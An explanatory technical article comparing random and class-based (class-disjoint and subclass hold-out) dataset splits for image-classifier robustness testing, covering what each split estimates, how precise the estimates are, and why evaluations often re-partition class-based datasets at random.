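# Random and class-based data splits in image robustness testing: why each is used and what each measures

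## What are the two ways of splitting an image dataset?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Developers train a model, now usually a neural network, on pictures that people have labelled, then test it on labelled pictures kept out of training. There are two main ways to split a dataset into these training and test sets. A random split assigns each image to a set by chance, so every class appears in both, and test accuracy measures how well the model labels new pictures of familiar kinds of thing. A class-based split puts whole classes, or whole subclasses such as single dog breeds, in only one set, so test accuracy measures how well the model handles kinds that were absent from its training. The choice matters in robustness testing, where researchers deliberately alter test images to find out whether the model still labels them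 correctly.

### Training, validation and test data

Most projects divide their data into three parts. Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, which are the network's numerical weights. They use the validation set to choose settings that training does not fix, such as the number of layers or when to stop training. They use the test set only to measure the finished model. The separation is necessary because a large network can memorise its training images, and because settings chosen for their validation score tend to score slightly better on the validation set than on other data.

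The random split assumes that images are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Identically distributed means that every image comes from the same source, so each has the same chance of showing, say, a beagle. Independent means that one image gives no information about the next, as with repeated throws of a die. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) points out that if a dataset consists of i.i.d. draws, splitting it randomly gives training and test data that follow the same distribution. Real photographs are often not independent, for example when ten frames come from one video, and shuffling does not fix this. Even so, almost any random division of single images is called an "i.i.d. split". Many of these splits are also stratified, which means that the images are shuffled within each class so that training and test data contain the same proportions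 of each class.

### What robustness testing adds

A robustness test changes the test images before the model labels them. The change, or perturbation, may be generic, such as noise or blur, in which case researchers call it a corruption. It may also be adversarial, meaning that an attack algorithm searches for a small alteration that makes this particular model fail. Take a model *f* and *n* test images *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with correct labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and write *x*ᵢ′ for the perturbed version of image *i*. Then

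clean accuracy = (number of images with *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) / *n*

robust accuracy = (number of images with *f*(*x*ᵢ′) = *y*ᵢ) / *n*

A model that labels 3,600 of 4,000 test images correctly before an attack and 2,000 after it has a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 50%. A corruption produces *x*ᵢ′ by a fixed recipe. An adversarial attack can use any *x*ᵢ′ within a set distance of the original, often so small that a person would not notice the difference. Robust accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper limit, since a better attack might find more errors.

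The choice of perturbation is separate from the choice of split. Blurring a photo of a beagle doesn't change its breed, so a robustness test on a random split covers altered images of familiar breeds but no unfamiliar breeds. Altered images and unfamiliar breeds are both kinds of distribution shift, which means any difference between the processes that produced the training and test data. An evaluation can include either kind, or combine them by using perturbed images of breeds that never appeared in training.

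### Three designs

Class-based splits take two forms, which differ in how they treat labels. In a class-disjoint split, every test label is new. The training set might hold 100 species of bird and the test set 100 other species. An ordinary classifier cannot be scored on these labels because it has outputs only for the training classes. If there were no puffins in training, it has no output for "puffin". Researchers have to test instead whether the model gives two puffin images similar representations, whether it can learn "puffin" from a handful of examples, or whether it can match a picture to a written description of the species.

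A subclass hold-out uses the same labels in training and testing but tests the model on subclasses it did not train on. The dataset needs both broad labels (superclasses), such as "dog", and finer ones (subclasses), such as breeds. A model might train on beagles and poodles labelled "dog", then be tested on whether it also labels huskies and dachshunds "dog". Because the labels stay the same, ordinary accuracy works as a measure. The BREEDS benchmarks, built from the large photograph collection ImageNet, are a well-known example. Researchers can also keep some beagle and poodle images for the test, then report accuracy on new images of the training subclasses (seen accuracy) alongside accuracy on the held-out subclasses (unseen accuracy).

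| | Random split | Class-disjoint split | Subclass hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit assigned to training or test | Single image | Whole class | Whole subclass |
| Labels in the test | Same as in training | All new | Same as in training |
| New in the test | Images | Images and classes | Images and subclasses |
| Usual score | Accuracy | Retrieval, few-shot accuracy, or matching to class descriptions | Accuracy, seen and unseen |
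| Example | New photos of beagles, after training on other beagles | Huskies to tell apart from other new breeds, after training on beagles and poodles by name | Huskies to label "dog", after training on beagles and poodles as "dog" |

The same division of image files can serve either class-based design, depending on the labels. If all the huskies and dachshunds are in the test set, the split is class-disjoint when the labels are breed names and a subclass hold-out when every breed is labeled "dog".

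### Why some datasets have class-based splits

Class-based splits came to robustness research from fields concerned with handling new classes. A random split would not work there, because the training and test sets would generally share the same classes.

Few-shot learning means teaching a model a new class from very few examples. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) set the standard test, the N-way k-shot task, in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. The model receives k labelled images from each of N classes that were absent from training, and must sort further images into those classes. The classes have to be new because a model that had already trained on hundreds of images of a class would not be learning it from a few. For quick experiments, Vinyals and colleagues made miniImageNet, which has 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with 600 images each, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels.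 They trained on 80 classes and tested on the other 20. Their best model reached 46.6% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks, where guessing gives 20%.

That first division left no separate classes for validation. The version now in general use has 64 training classes, 16 validation classes and 20 test classes. *TADAM* (Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste, 2018) credits it to *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning* (Ravi and Larochelle, 2017). Developers can use the 16 validation classes, which are absent from training, to choose settings without touching the test classes. *Thoughts on Progress Made and Challenges Ahead in Few-Shot Learning* (Larochelle, 2018) shows the same arrangement, with one set of tasks for choosing settings and another, on classes absent from training, for the final measurement.

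Setlur and colleagues argue that miniImageNet's split is not i.i.d., even though the dataset's classes were chosen at random. Researchers in few-shot learning sample tasks, each a group of classes, and dividing the classes at random does not divide the tasks at random. A simple calculation supports this argument. If each test task consisted of five classes drawn at random from all 100, only about one task in 200 would contain none of the 64 training classes, whereas every test task in miniImageNet excludes them.

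The choice of test classes also greatly affects the score. Vinyals and colleagues ran two versions of their test on the full ImageNet, each with 118 classes removed from training. In the first, they removed classes at random, and their model scored 93.2% on 5-way 1-shot tasks drawn from those classes. In the second, they removed all the dogs, and the model scored 58.8% on dog tasks, slightly below the 59.8% of their baseline, a standard classifier network. Part of the gap comes from the task itself, because five dog breeds are harder to tell apart than five unrelated objects. But a comparison network trained on every class, including dogs, scored about 99% on the same kind of dog task, so a model that had trained on the breeds could separate them easily enough.

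Oreshkin and colleagues deliberately chose a hard class split. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images in 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses, and divided it along superclass boundaries to minimize the overlap in information between the parts. They used the 60 classes of 12 superclasses for training and split the other 40 equally between validation and test. This is nearly the opposite of a subclass hold-out, which needs every superclass on both sides of the split.

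Image retrieval is the second source of class-based splits. A retrieval system takes a query picture and finds other pictures of the same thing, such as a catalogue photo of a lamp that a shopper has photographed. Catalogues change, so the system has to work for products that did not exist when it was trained. In *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*, Song, Xiang and colleagues (2015) wanted to train a general sense of similarity, so they allowed no class to appear in both training and test. They scored their model with Recall@K, the share of test images for which at least one of the K most similar images in the rest of the test set belongs to the same class. The model doesn't need an output for each class to be scored this way, so Recall@K works on classes that are new to the model.

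*Deep Metric Learning using Similarities from Nonlinear Rank Approximations* (2019) credits Song and colleagues with introducing this protocol, which they applied to three datasets. CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and Cars196 contains photographs of 196 car models. The third, Stanford Online Products, which Song and colleagues collected from eBay listings, has 22,634 products with about five pictures each. A random 80/20 split would leave about one test picture per product, and an ordinary classifier would need more than 22,000 outputs, with about four training pictures for each.

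| Dataset | Training classes (images) | Validation classes (images) | Test classes (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 64 (38,400) | 16 (9,600) | 20 (12,000) |
| CUB-200-2011 | 100 (5,864) | none | 100 (5,924) |
| Cars196 | 98 (8,054) | none | 98 (8,131) |
| Stanford Online Products | 11,318 (59,551) | none | 11,316 (60,502) |

Researchers still use these retrieval splits. Wang, Shi and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Reconstruction Feedback for Robust Fine-grained Generalization*, use all three unchanged and describe the test categories as strictly unseen in training. Their model's top result is a bird of the right species for 76.6% of CUB queries (Recall@1). However, like Song and colleagues, they start from a network already trained on ImageNet, and Caltech, which hosts the CUB dataset, warns that CUB's images overlap with ImageNet's. The network may therefore have been trained on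 some of the test photographs, even though the species are new to the retrieval training.

In zero-shot learning, the third field, the model gets no example pictures of the test classes and has to work from descriptions. CUB suits this because Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, supplied 312 yes-or-no attributes for its images, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. A typical method trains a model to recognise these attributes on one set of species. To identify a new species, it compares the attributes it detects in a picture with those listed for each candidate species and picks the best match. Zero-shot learning requires a class-disjoint split by definition, since even one training picture of a test species would give the model an example of that class.

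The phrase "original class-based split" can therefore be misleading. It sometimes refers to a published division such as those in the table, and sometimes to a dataset's original labels, such as the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which a researcher reuses as subclasses under broader headings. For two of the four datasets in the table, CUB and Cars196, the class-based split is not the original one. In the benchmarks of Wah and colleagues, a model assigns each picture to one of all 200 species, and the standard CUB split listed in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue divides images rather than classes, with 5,994 for training and 5,794 for test. The same catalogue lists 8,144 training and 8,041 test images for Cars196, with each class (typically a make, model and year) split roughly in half. These totals are so close to the ones in the table that "about half for training" describes either split, so readers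 have to check the exact counts or the list of classes to tell which one a paper used. Many robustness evaluations also pool the images of a class-based dataset and divide them again at random, so that an ordinary classifier can be scored on a fixed set of labels.

### A running example

An invented dataset makes the designs easier to compare. It has 10 superclasses, each with 4 subclasses of 500 images, for a total of 40 subclasses and 20,000 images. For example, the superclass "dog" contains the subclasses beagle, poodle, husky and dachshund. The classifier has 10 outputs, one for each superclass.

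A stratified random 80/20 split puts 400 images of each subclass in the training set and 100 in the test set. This gives 16,000 training images and 4,000 test images, with all 40 subclasses in both sets. Any validation images are taken from the 16,000 training images.

For a subclass hold-out, the researcher removes 2 subclasses from each superclass, such as husky and dachshund from "dog". All 500 images from each of the 20 removed subclasses go into the test set, giving 10,000 test images of unseen subclasses. The researcher splits the images of the other 20 subclasses 80/20 as before, into 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images of seen subclasses. The researcher then measures the same classifier's seen accuracy on the 2,000 test images and its unseen accuracy on the 10,000. Repeating both measurements on perturbed test images gives the robust seen and unseen accuracies.

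The hold-out split halves the training set from 16,000 images to 8,000, so a model trained on it may do worse than one trained on the random split simply because it was trained on fewer images. Comparing seen and unseen accuracy avoids this problem because both figures come from the same model. Comparing the two splits requires a random-split model that was also trained on 8,000 images.

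## What quantity does each split estimate, and how precisely?

A random split estimates a model's accuracy on the mix of subclasses in the training data, while a subclass hold-out estimates its accuracy on subclasses absent from training. The precision of the random-split estimate depends on the number of test images. When a hold-out is used to estimate accuracy on new subclasses in general, precision depends mainly on the number of subclasses in the test, which is usually far smaller than the number of images.

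### A class as a mixture of subclasses

Write *x* for an image, *y* for its label and *z* for its subclass. Images labelled "dog" come from several breeds, so their distribution is a weighted average of the breeds' distributions:

P(*x* | *y*) = sum over *z* of P(*z* | *y*) × P(*x* | *z*, *y*)

The vertical bar means "given". P(*z* | *y*) is the share of subclass *z* among images with label *y*, and P(*x* | *z*, *y*) describes how images of that subclass vary, for example in pose and lighting. In the running example, each of the four breeds makes up 500 of the 2,000 dog images, so P(beagle | dog) is 1/4.

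A model's risk is its expected loss, where the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one 0, the risk is simply the probability of an error, or 1 minus the accuracy. Let *e*(*z*) be the probability that the model mislabels a random image of subclass *z*, and let *w*(*z*) be the share of that subclass in the data as a whole. Then

risk = sum over *z* of *w*(*z*) × *e*(*z*)

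The split determines each subclass's weight in the training and test mixtures. In the stratified random split, all 40 subclasses have a weight of 1/40 in both, so the test error estimates the risk under the training mixture. In the hold-out, 20 subclasses have a weight of 1/20 in training and 0 in the unseen test, and the other 20 have the reverse. The unseen test error therefore estimates the risk under a mixture that shares no subclasses with the training mixture.

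*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world distribution shifts, uses the same notation for many kinds of groups, such as hospitals and camera locations, and calls them domains. In its terms, a subclass hold-out is a case of "domain generalization", where the training and test domains are disjoint. In a "subpopulation shift", the domains stay the same but their proportions change.

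A random split measures the error on each subclass separately, so its results can be reweighted if the proportions change. Suppose a model is right on 95% of beagles, 95% of poodles, 90% of huskies and 80% of dachshunds. Its accuracy on dogs is 90% if the breeds are equally common. At a clinic where 70% of the dogs are dachshunds and each of the other breeds makes up 10%, its accuracy is 84%. But if the clinic also treats a fifth breed, the random split provides no figure for that breed, and reweighting the other four can't supply one.

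### Robust risk

Adversarial robustness has a matching definition. *Ignition Phase* (2025) defines adversarial risk as the expected loss under the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

robust risk = expected value, over (*x*, *y*) drawn from P, of the largest loss on any *x*′ within distance *ε* of *x*

With a loss of 0 or 1, robust risk is the probability that the model mislabels a random test image or any allowed variant of it, as *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) defines it. The unaltered image is one of the allowed variants, so robust risk cannot be lower than ordinary risk. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes that the two are equal when *ε* is zero.

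The search for the worst case takes place separately around each image, and the average over images comes afterwards. Robust risk therefore splits into subclasses in the same way as ordinary risk. If *r*(*z*) is the probability of an error on subclass *z* under the worst allowed perturbation, then

robust risk = sum over *z* of *w*(*z*) × *r*(*z*)

With the same weights as before, a random split estimates robust risk under the training mixture, and a hold-out estimates it under the non-overlapping one. "Worst case" here refers only to small changes around images already in the test set, not to unfamiliar subclasses. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) reports that most existing evaluations of robustness use images from the distribution on which the model was trained. Results from those evaluations therefore estimate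 robust risk under the training mixture.

### Confidence intervals on a random split

A test set is a sample, so a different one would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For scores that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language-model tests, gives the usual formula, in which *A* is the measured accuracy and *n* the number of independent test items:

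standard error = √(*A* × (1 − *A*) / *n*)

If a model scores 90% on the 4,000 test images of the random split, that score has a standard error of 0.47 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 89.1% to 90.9%. If researchers repeated the procedure with fresh test sets, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the mixture.

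This calculation assumes only that the test images are independent draws from the mixture and that the developers finished the model before they looked at the test. Under these assumptions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, guarantees that for any classifier and any distribution of images, the accuracy measured on 4,000 images falls within 2.2 points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

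The same formula works for robust accuracy, since each attacked image also counts as right or wrong. At 50% robust accuracy on 4,000 images, the standard error is 0.79 percentage points. But it applies only to accuracy under the attack tested, which is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy however many images are used.

### Why the guarantee stops at the tested subclasses

A hold-out test gives an equally good interval for the subclasses it contains. Its 10,000 images of huskies, dachshunds and the 18 other held-out subclasses are new draws from those subclasses, so the formula applies. It is harder to draw a conclusion about unseen subclasses in general.

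The data alone cannot support a narrow interval for accuracy on a new subclass. In the running example, a 41st subclass could be a dog breed that closely resembles huskies or one that closely resembles cats. The training images, the model and every test score would be identical in the two cases, yet the model might label nearly all of the new dogs correctly if they resemble huskies and almost none if they resemble cats. No narrow interval computed from those scores could be correct in both cases. Koh and colleagues accept this limit in designing their benchmark. They write that models cannot be expected to generalise to arbitrary shifts, and they note that training and test domains are typically similar, which makes the problem tractable.

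Any conclusion about further subclasses therefore needs an assumption that connects them to the tested ones, usually that the tested subclasses are a random sample from a larger population. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, make this assumption for whole classes, which they treat as independent draws from a population of possible classes. They argue that the set of classes in a dataset is often somewhat arbitrary. For Caltech-256, an image dataset, students proposed keywords and the developers gathered matching images from the web. Zheng and colleagues concede that the assumption is only approximate, because people choose many classes by hand. Randomly dividing a dataset's classes does not remove this problem, since it samples only from that dataset's classes, not from all the classes that a model might be given.

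### Counting subclasses instead of images

If the sampling assumption holds, the precision of a hold-out is easy to calculate. Suppose the test contains *K* subclasses with *m* images each. The model's true accuracy differs from one subclass to another, with a mean of *μ* and a standard deviation of *τ* across the population. The average accuracy in the test then has

standard error = √( *τ*² / *K* + (*μ*(1 − *μ*) − *τ*²) / (*K* × *m*) )

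The term *τ*²/*K* comes from the choice of subclasses, and the rest comes from the choice of images within them. Adding images shrinks only the part that depends on *m*.

In the running example, suppose the model labels 60% of the 10,000 unseen images correctly. The image-level formula gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or 0.49 points. Now suppose accuracy varies between subclasses with a standard deviation of 20 points. The model might, for example, label 80% of huskies but 40% of dachshunds correctly. The choice of subclasses then contributes 0.2² / 20 = 0.002 to the squared standard error, and the choice of images contributes 0.20 / 10,000 = 0.00002. The square root of the total is about 4.5 points, roughly nine times the image-level figure. The 10,000 images therefore estimate accuracy on the wider population about as precisely as 119 images that each come from a different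 subclass.

The table keeps the same mean and spread but changes the design of the test. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Held-out subclasses | Images of each | Total images | Image-level standard error | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.55 | 4.69 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.49 | 4.49 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.15 | 4.47 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.49 | 1.48 |
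| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduces the error when the number of subclasses stays at 20, but spreading 10,000 images over 200 subclasses cuts it by two thirds.

The 20-point spread is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A spread of 10 points would give a standard error of 2.3 points, and a spread of 5 points would give 1.2. Researchers can estimate the standard error from the test results by computing the accuracy on each held-out subclass, taking the standard deviation of those 20 figures and dividing it by √20. Because so few subclasses give an uncertain standard deviation, the interval should use Student's t-distribution, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.09 in the example. The interval then runs from about 51% to 69%, compared with 59% to 61% from the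 image-level formula.

The calculation also treats the 20 subclasses as one simple random sample, whereas the running example takes two from each of ten superclasses. Every repetition of the test would include the same ten superclasses, so differences between them do not add to the chance variation. If much of the spread lies between superclasses, for example because every kind of truck is easier than every kind of dog, then 4.5 points is too high.

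### When each figure is the right one

The standard error of 0.49 points applies if the 20 held-out subclasses are the only new ones that matter, as when a wildlife agency knows exactly which 20 species will appear at a new site. (The exact figure is slightly lower, 0.45 points, because the image-level formula also treats differences between subclasses as chance variation, and those differences are fixed when the list is fixed.) The standard error of 4.5 points applies if the 20 subclasses represent a much larger population. Between these cases, the standard error depends on how much of the population the test includes. If the researcher had picked the 20 at random from 80 unseen subclasses, the standard error for the average over all 80 would be 3.9 points.

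Economists face the same choice when their data come in groups such as states or schools. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 groups, where a treatment had one effect in half the groups and the opposite effect in the other half. They then sampled 1% of the units at random, which included units from all 100 groups. Over 10,000 repetitions, 95% intervals from the ordinary standard error contained the true average effect 95.0% of the time. The group-level standard error was about seven times as large, and its intervals were much wider than necessary, containing the true value every time. If the 100 groups had been drawn at random from 1,000, the group-level error would have been correct. Abadie and colleagues stress that researchers cannot tell from the sample which situation applies,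 because it contains no information about the missing groups. Researchers have to decide from what they know about how the data arose.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this distinction to AI benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

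### Subclasses as random effects

Statisticians call a quantity such as the accuracy on one subclass a random effect if they treat its value as a draw from a population, and a fixed effect if they treat it as a feature of the particular cases in the study. A mixed model contains both. In a simple mixed model for a hold-out test, each image's chance of being labeled correctly depends on an overall average and a random effect for its subclass. Fitting the model estimates how much the subclasses differ, even when they have unequal numbers of images.

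Psychologists recognized this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) cites warnings dating back to 1973 about experiments in which many people respond to a small set of words or faces. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, describe a brain-imaging experiment that uses a few nouns and a few verbs. If the analysis treats the words as fixed, its result holds only for those words, but the researchers would normally want to report a difference between nouns and verbs in general. Westfall and colleagues sampled 100 brain-imaging experiments and found 63 that used several stimuli and clearly needed a conclusion that applied beyond those stimuli.

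Simulations by Westfall and colleagues show the same pattern as the table above. When stimuli varied moderately, adding random stimulus effects to the model reduced the standardised effect, a measure of the strength of the evidence, by an average of 17% in experiments with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. With 64 participants and only 16 stimuli, the reduction was 67%. Omitting these effects therefore overstated the evidence most in experiments with many participants and few stimuli, which resemble a hold-out with many images of few subclasses.

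However, random effects do not make a sample representative. The research-methods blog Data Colada notes that earlier papers on stimulus selection largely or entirely ignored how researchers choose their stimuli and implicitly treated any sample as random. The same objection applies to a hold-out whose designer picked 20 convenient subclasses.

### How large the difference is in real tests

In few-shot image classification, the usual confidence intervals leave out much of this uncertainty. Researchers typically draw hundreds of small tasks from one test set, reusing the same images repeatedly. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that the resulting interval shows how much the score would change with new tasks from the same images, not with new images. They compared it with an interval from tasks that never share an image.

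Each task used 100 images, so an aircraft dataset with 1,500 test images could supply at most 15 tasks that shared no images. The usual method drew 600 tasks by reusing images. For one model, it gave an accuracy of 75.8% ± 0.85 points, while the tasks without shared images gave 69.9% ± 5.59 points. On Quickdraw, a collection of drawings with 7.7 million test images, the interval was narrower without reuse (± 0.36 points, compared with ± 0.66 for the usual method), because there were enough images for far more than 600 separate tasks. Even the intervals without reuse may understate the uncertainty about accuracy on new classes, since two tasks that share no images can still share a class.

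Miller measured how grouping affects the standard error in real language tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The size of the correction depends on the data, so the spread between subclasses needs to be measured in each hold-out.

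A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score, because both models tend to do badly on the same cases. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between the accuracies of two methods on tasks from a traffic sign dataset. If the accuracies of two models in the running example correlated this strongly across the 20 unseen subclasses, and both had the 20-point spread, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3.6 points, compared with 6.4 if the two scores were treated as unrelated. To get the smaller figure, a researcher subtracts one model's accuracy from the other's on each subclass and takes the standard error of the mean of the 20 differences.

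### Predicting accuracy on more classes

Another problem with class-disjoint tests is that identification becomes harder as the number of candidates grows. A face-recognition system that picks the right person out of 100 may fail with 10,000. A subclass hold-out avoids this problem because the number of labels stays the same.

Zheng and colleagues found a formula for the effect. It applies to systems that score each class separately, for example by the distance between a new photograph and one stored photograph of each person. For an image *x*, let *C*(*x*) be the probability that its correct class scores higher than one randomly chosen wrong class. With *k* classes, the correct one has to beat *k* − 1 rivals, so

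expected accuracy with *k* classes = average over images of *C*(*x*) to the power *k* − 1

If *C*(*x*) is 0.99 for every image, the expected accuracy is 91% with 10 classes and 37% with 100. If *C*(*x*) is 1 for half the images and 0.98 for the other half, the average is still 0.99, but the expected accuracy with 100 classes is 57%. Predicting accuracy therefore requires the whole distribution of *C*(*x*), not just its average.

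Zheng and colleagues tested such predictions on photographs of 1,672 people. When their method used random subsets of 100 people to predict accuracy on the full set, its typical error was 11.3 points. With subsets of 400, the error fell to 5.0 points. An older method had smaller errors on these data, 5.3 and 2.4 points. In a test on printed Telugu characters, they used 20 characters to predict a simple classifier's accuracy on 400. They predicted 88%, but the true accuracy was 71%. Starting from 100 characters, they predicted 72%.

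Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, trained a small neural network to estimate *C*(*x*). They used it to predict accuracy on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes from samples of 10 classes, and their average error was 18% lower than with Zheng and colleagues' method. They found that the choice of starting classes still added considerable noise, since a prediction is unlikely to be accurate if those classes are unusually easy or hard.

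All these predictions assume that the new classes come from the same population as the old ones. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, analysed what can happen when they do not. Their example is a system for recognising people that trains mostly on blond people and then has to tell apart mostly dark-haired ones. Their mathematical model has two types of class, and different image features separate the classes of each type. Training favours the features that work for the more common type. If the other type is more common in the test, the system separates the new classes poorly, even though the images within each class vary as before. A standard error computed from classes like those in training would not reflect this drop in performance, however many classes the test contained.

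## Why do many robustness evaluations re-partition at random?

Some datasets are published with a class-based split, and an ordinary classifier cannot name a class that was absent from its training. Researchers who want to test such a classifier therefore pool the images and divide them again at random. Re-partitioning also separates the effect of a perturbation from the effect of unfamiliar classes, gives the same kind of score as standard benchmarks, and provides validation data that match the test data. However, the researchers learn nothing about new sub-populations and can't compare their results with results on the published split.

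### An ordinary classifier needs familiar labels

An ordinary classifier trained on miniImageNet's 64 training classes has 0% clean and robust accuracy on the 20 test classes, however well it copes with noise, because it can only predict classes it was trained on. If the researcher pools all 100 classes and splits the images of each at random, the classifier is tested on new images of classes it has learned, and both scores become informative.

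Researchers who test classifiers on unknown classes have to use a score other than accuracy. ImageNet-O contains images from classes that a standard ImageNet model has not trained on. *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (2024) reports accuracy on several other robustness test sets, but on ImageNet-O it reports how well the model detects anomalous images.

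The alternative is to change the model. Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Visual Representation Learning With Multi-modal Prior Knowledge For Image Classification*, trained networks on 43 classes of German road signs and tested them on Chinese signs. On the 25 classes that the two datasets share, a standard network, ResNet-50, labelled 71.5% of the Chinese signs correctly. To cover all 58 Chinese classes, they had to replace the network's output layer and retrain it with a few Chinese images. ResNet-50 then scored 68.4% with one training image per class and 98.7% with five. Those two scores measure how well the network learns new signs from examples, rather than how well it recognises familiar signs in a new style.

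An ordinary classifier has to be tested on labels it was trained on, which rules out a class-disjoint split but still allows a subclass hold-out. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses a smaller version of ImageNet with broad labels, because adversarial training (training on attacked images) takes a lot of computation on the full dataset. The label "dog" covers 118 ImageNet classes and "bird" covers 21. The models are trained and tested on the same ImageNet classes, but the broad labels would also have allowed a test on, say, 59 kinds of dog that were absent from training.

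### Separating the perturbation from unfamiliar classes

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used corruption benchmark made of altered copies of an ordinary test set. The benchmark applies 15 corruptions, such as snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, to the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which show the same 1,000 classes as the training set. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of every image, or 3.75 million in total. Models are trained on ordinary images, and the corruptions appear only in the test.

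The definition of corruption robustness in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* uses the same distribution of images, D, as clean accuracy:

corruption robustness = average, over corruptions *c*, of the probability that *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*, for (*x*, *y*) drawn from D

Clean accuracy is the same probability without *c*, so any gap between the two comes from the corruption. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) describe benchmarks of this type as "strictly measuring the impact of corruptions", and contrast them with tests on new domains, where the images have no one-to-one match with the originals.

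Testing the same images clean and corrupted also makes the estimate of the accuracy drop more precise. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% when a researcher blurs 2,000 test images. If the clean and blurred images were separate samples, the standard error of the 30-point difference would be 1.28 points. If they are the same images, and the model gets no blurred image right that it got wrong when clean, the standard error is 1.02 points.

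Comparing ImageNet-C's two main summary scores shows why the clean baseline matters. The corruption error is the sum of a model's error rates at a corruption's five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network. The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's clean error rate, so it measures only the decline in accuracy. Averaged over the 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage, the corruption error was 76.7 for ResNet-50, against 100 for AlexNet by definition. ResNet-50's clean error rate was also much lower, 23.9% against 43.5%. On the relative measure, many of the later networks did worse than AlexNet. The later networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

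A researcher can isolate the effect of a perturbation by testing the same images with and without it. This works as well with unfamiliar breeds as with familiar ones, so the comparison does not require a random split. The effects of perturbation and unfamiliarity are mixed only when someone compares clean accuracy on familiar subclasses with perturbed accuracy on unfamiliar ones. An earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), had one dataset for corruptions and a separate one for unexpected instances of known classes.

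Some test sets have no clean originals to compare with. ImageNet-R, for example, contains 30,000 paintings, sketches and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, without matching photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses ordinary images of the same 200 classes as a baseline and restricts the models' answers to those classes in both tests. The possible labels are then the same, but the objects, poses and backgrounds still differ.

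### Comparison with standard benchmarks

Re-partitioning a class-based dataset at random lets researchers report accuracy on altered images of familiar classes, as they do with ImageNet-based test sets. According to *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), researchers commonly use test sets that are compatible with ImageNet classifiers, including ImageNet-C and sets with new viewpoints or artistic styles. Sharing a test set makes it harder to pick favourable results, which was a stated aim of ImageNet-C.

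Results on a re-split miniImageNet are not interchangeable with results on ImageNet-C. A re-split miniImageNet has 100 possible labels instead of 1,000, and its images are only 84 pixels wide. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* reports that results on even smaller images, 32 pixels wide, did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. ImageNet-C is also built from ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class, so it lacks corrupted copies of at least 550 of the 600 images in each miniImageNet class. Researchers have to apply the corruptions to those images themselves.

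The *mini imagenet* dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is closer to the standard benchmark. It contains images from 100 ImageNet classes at their original sizes. Its 50,000 training and 10,000 validation images come from ImageNet's training set, and its 5,000 test images are all of ImageNet's validation images for those classes. ImageNet-C already includes corrupted copies of these 5,000 images, but choosing among 100 labels is still easier than choosing among 1,000.

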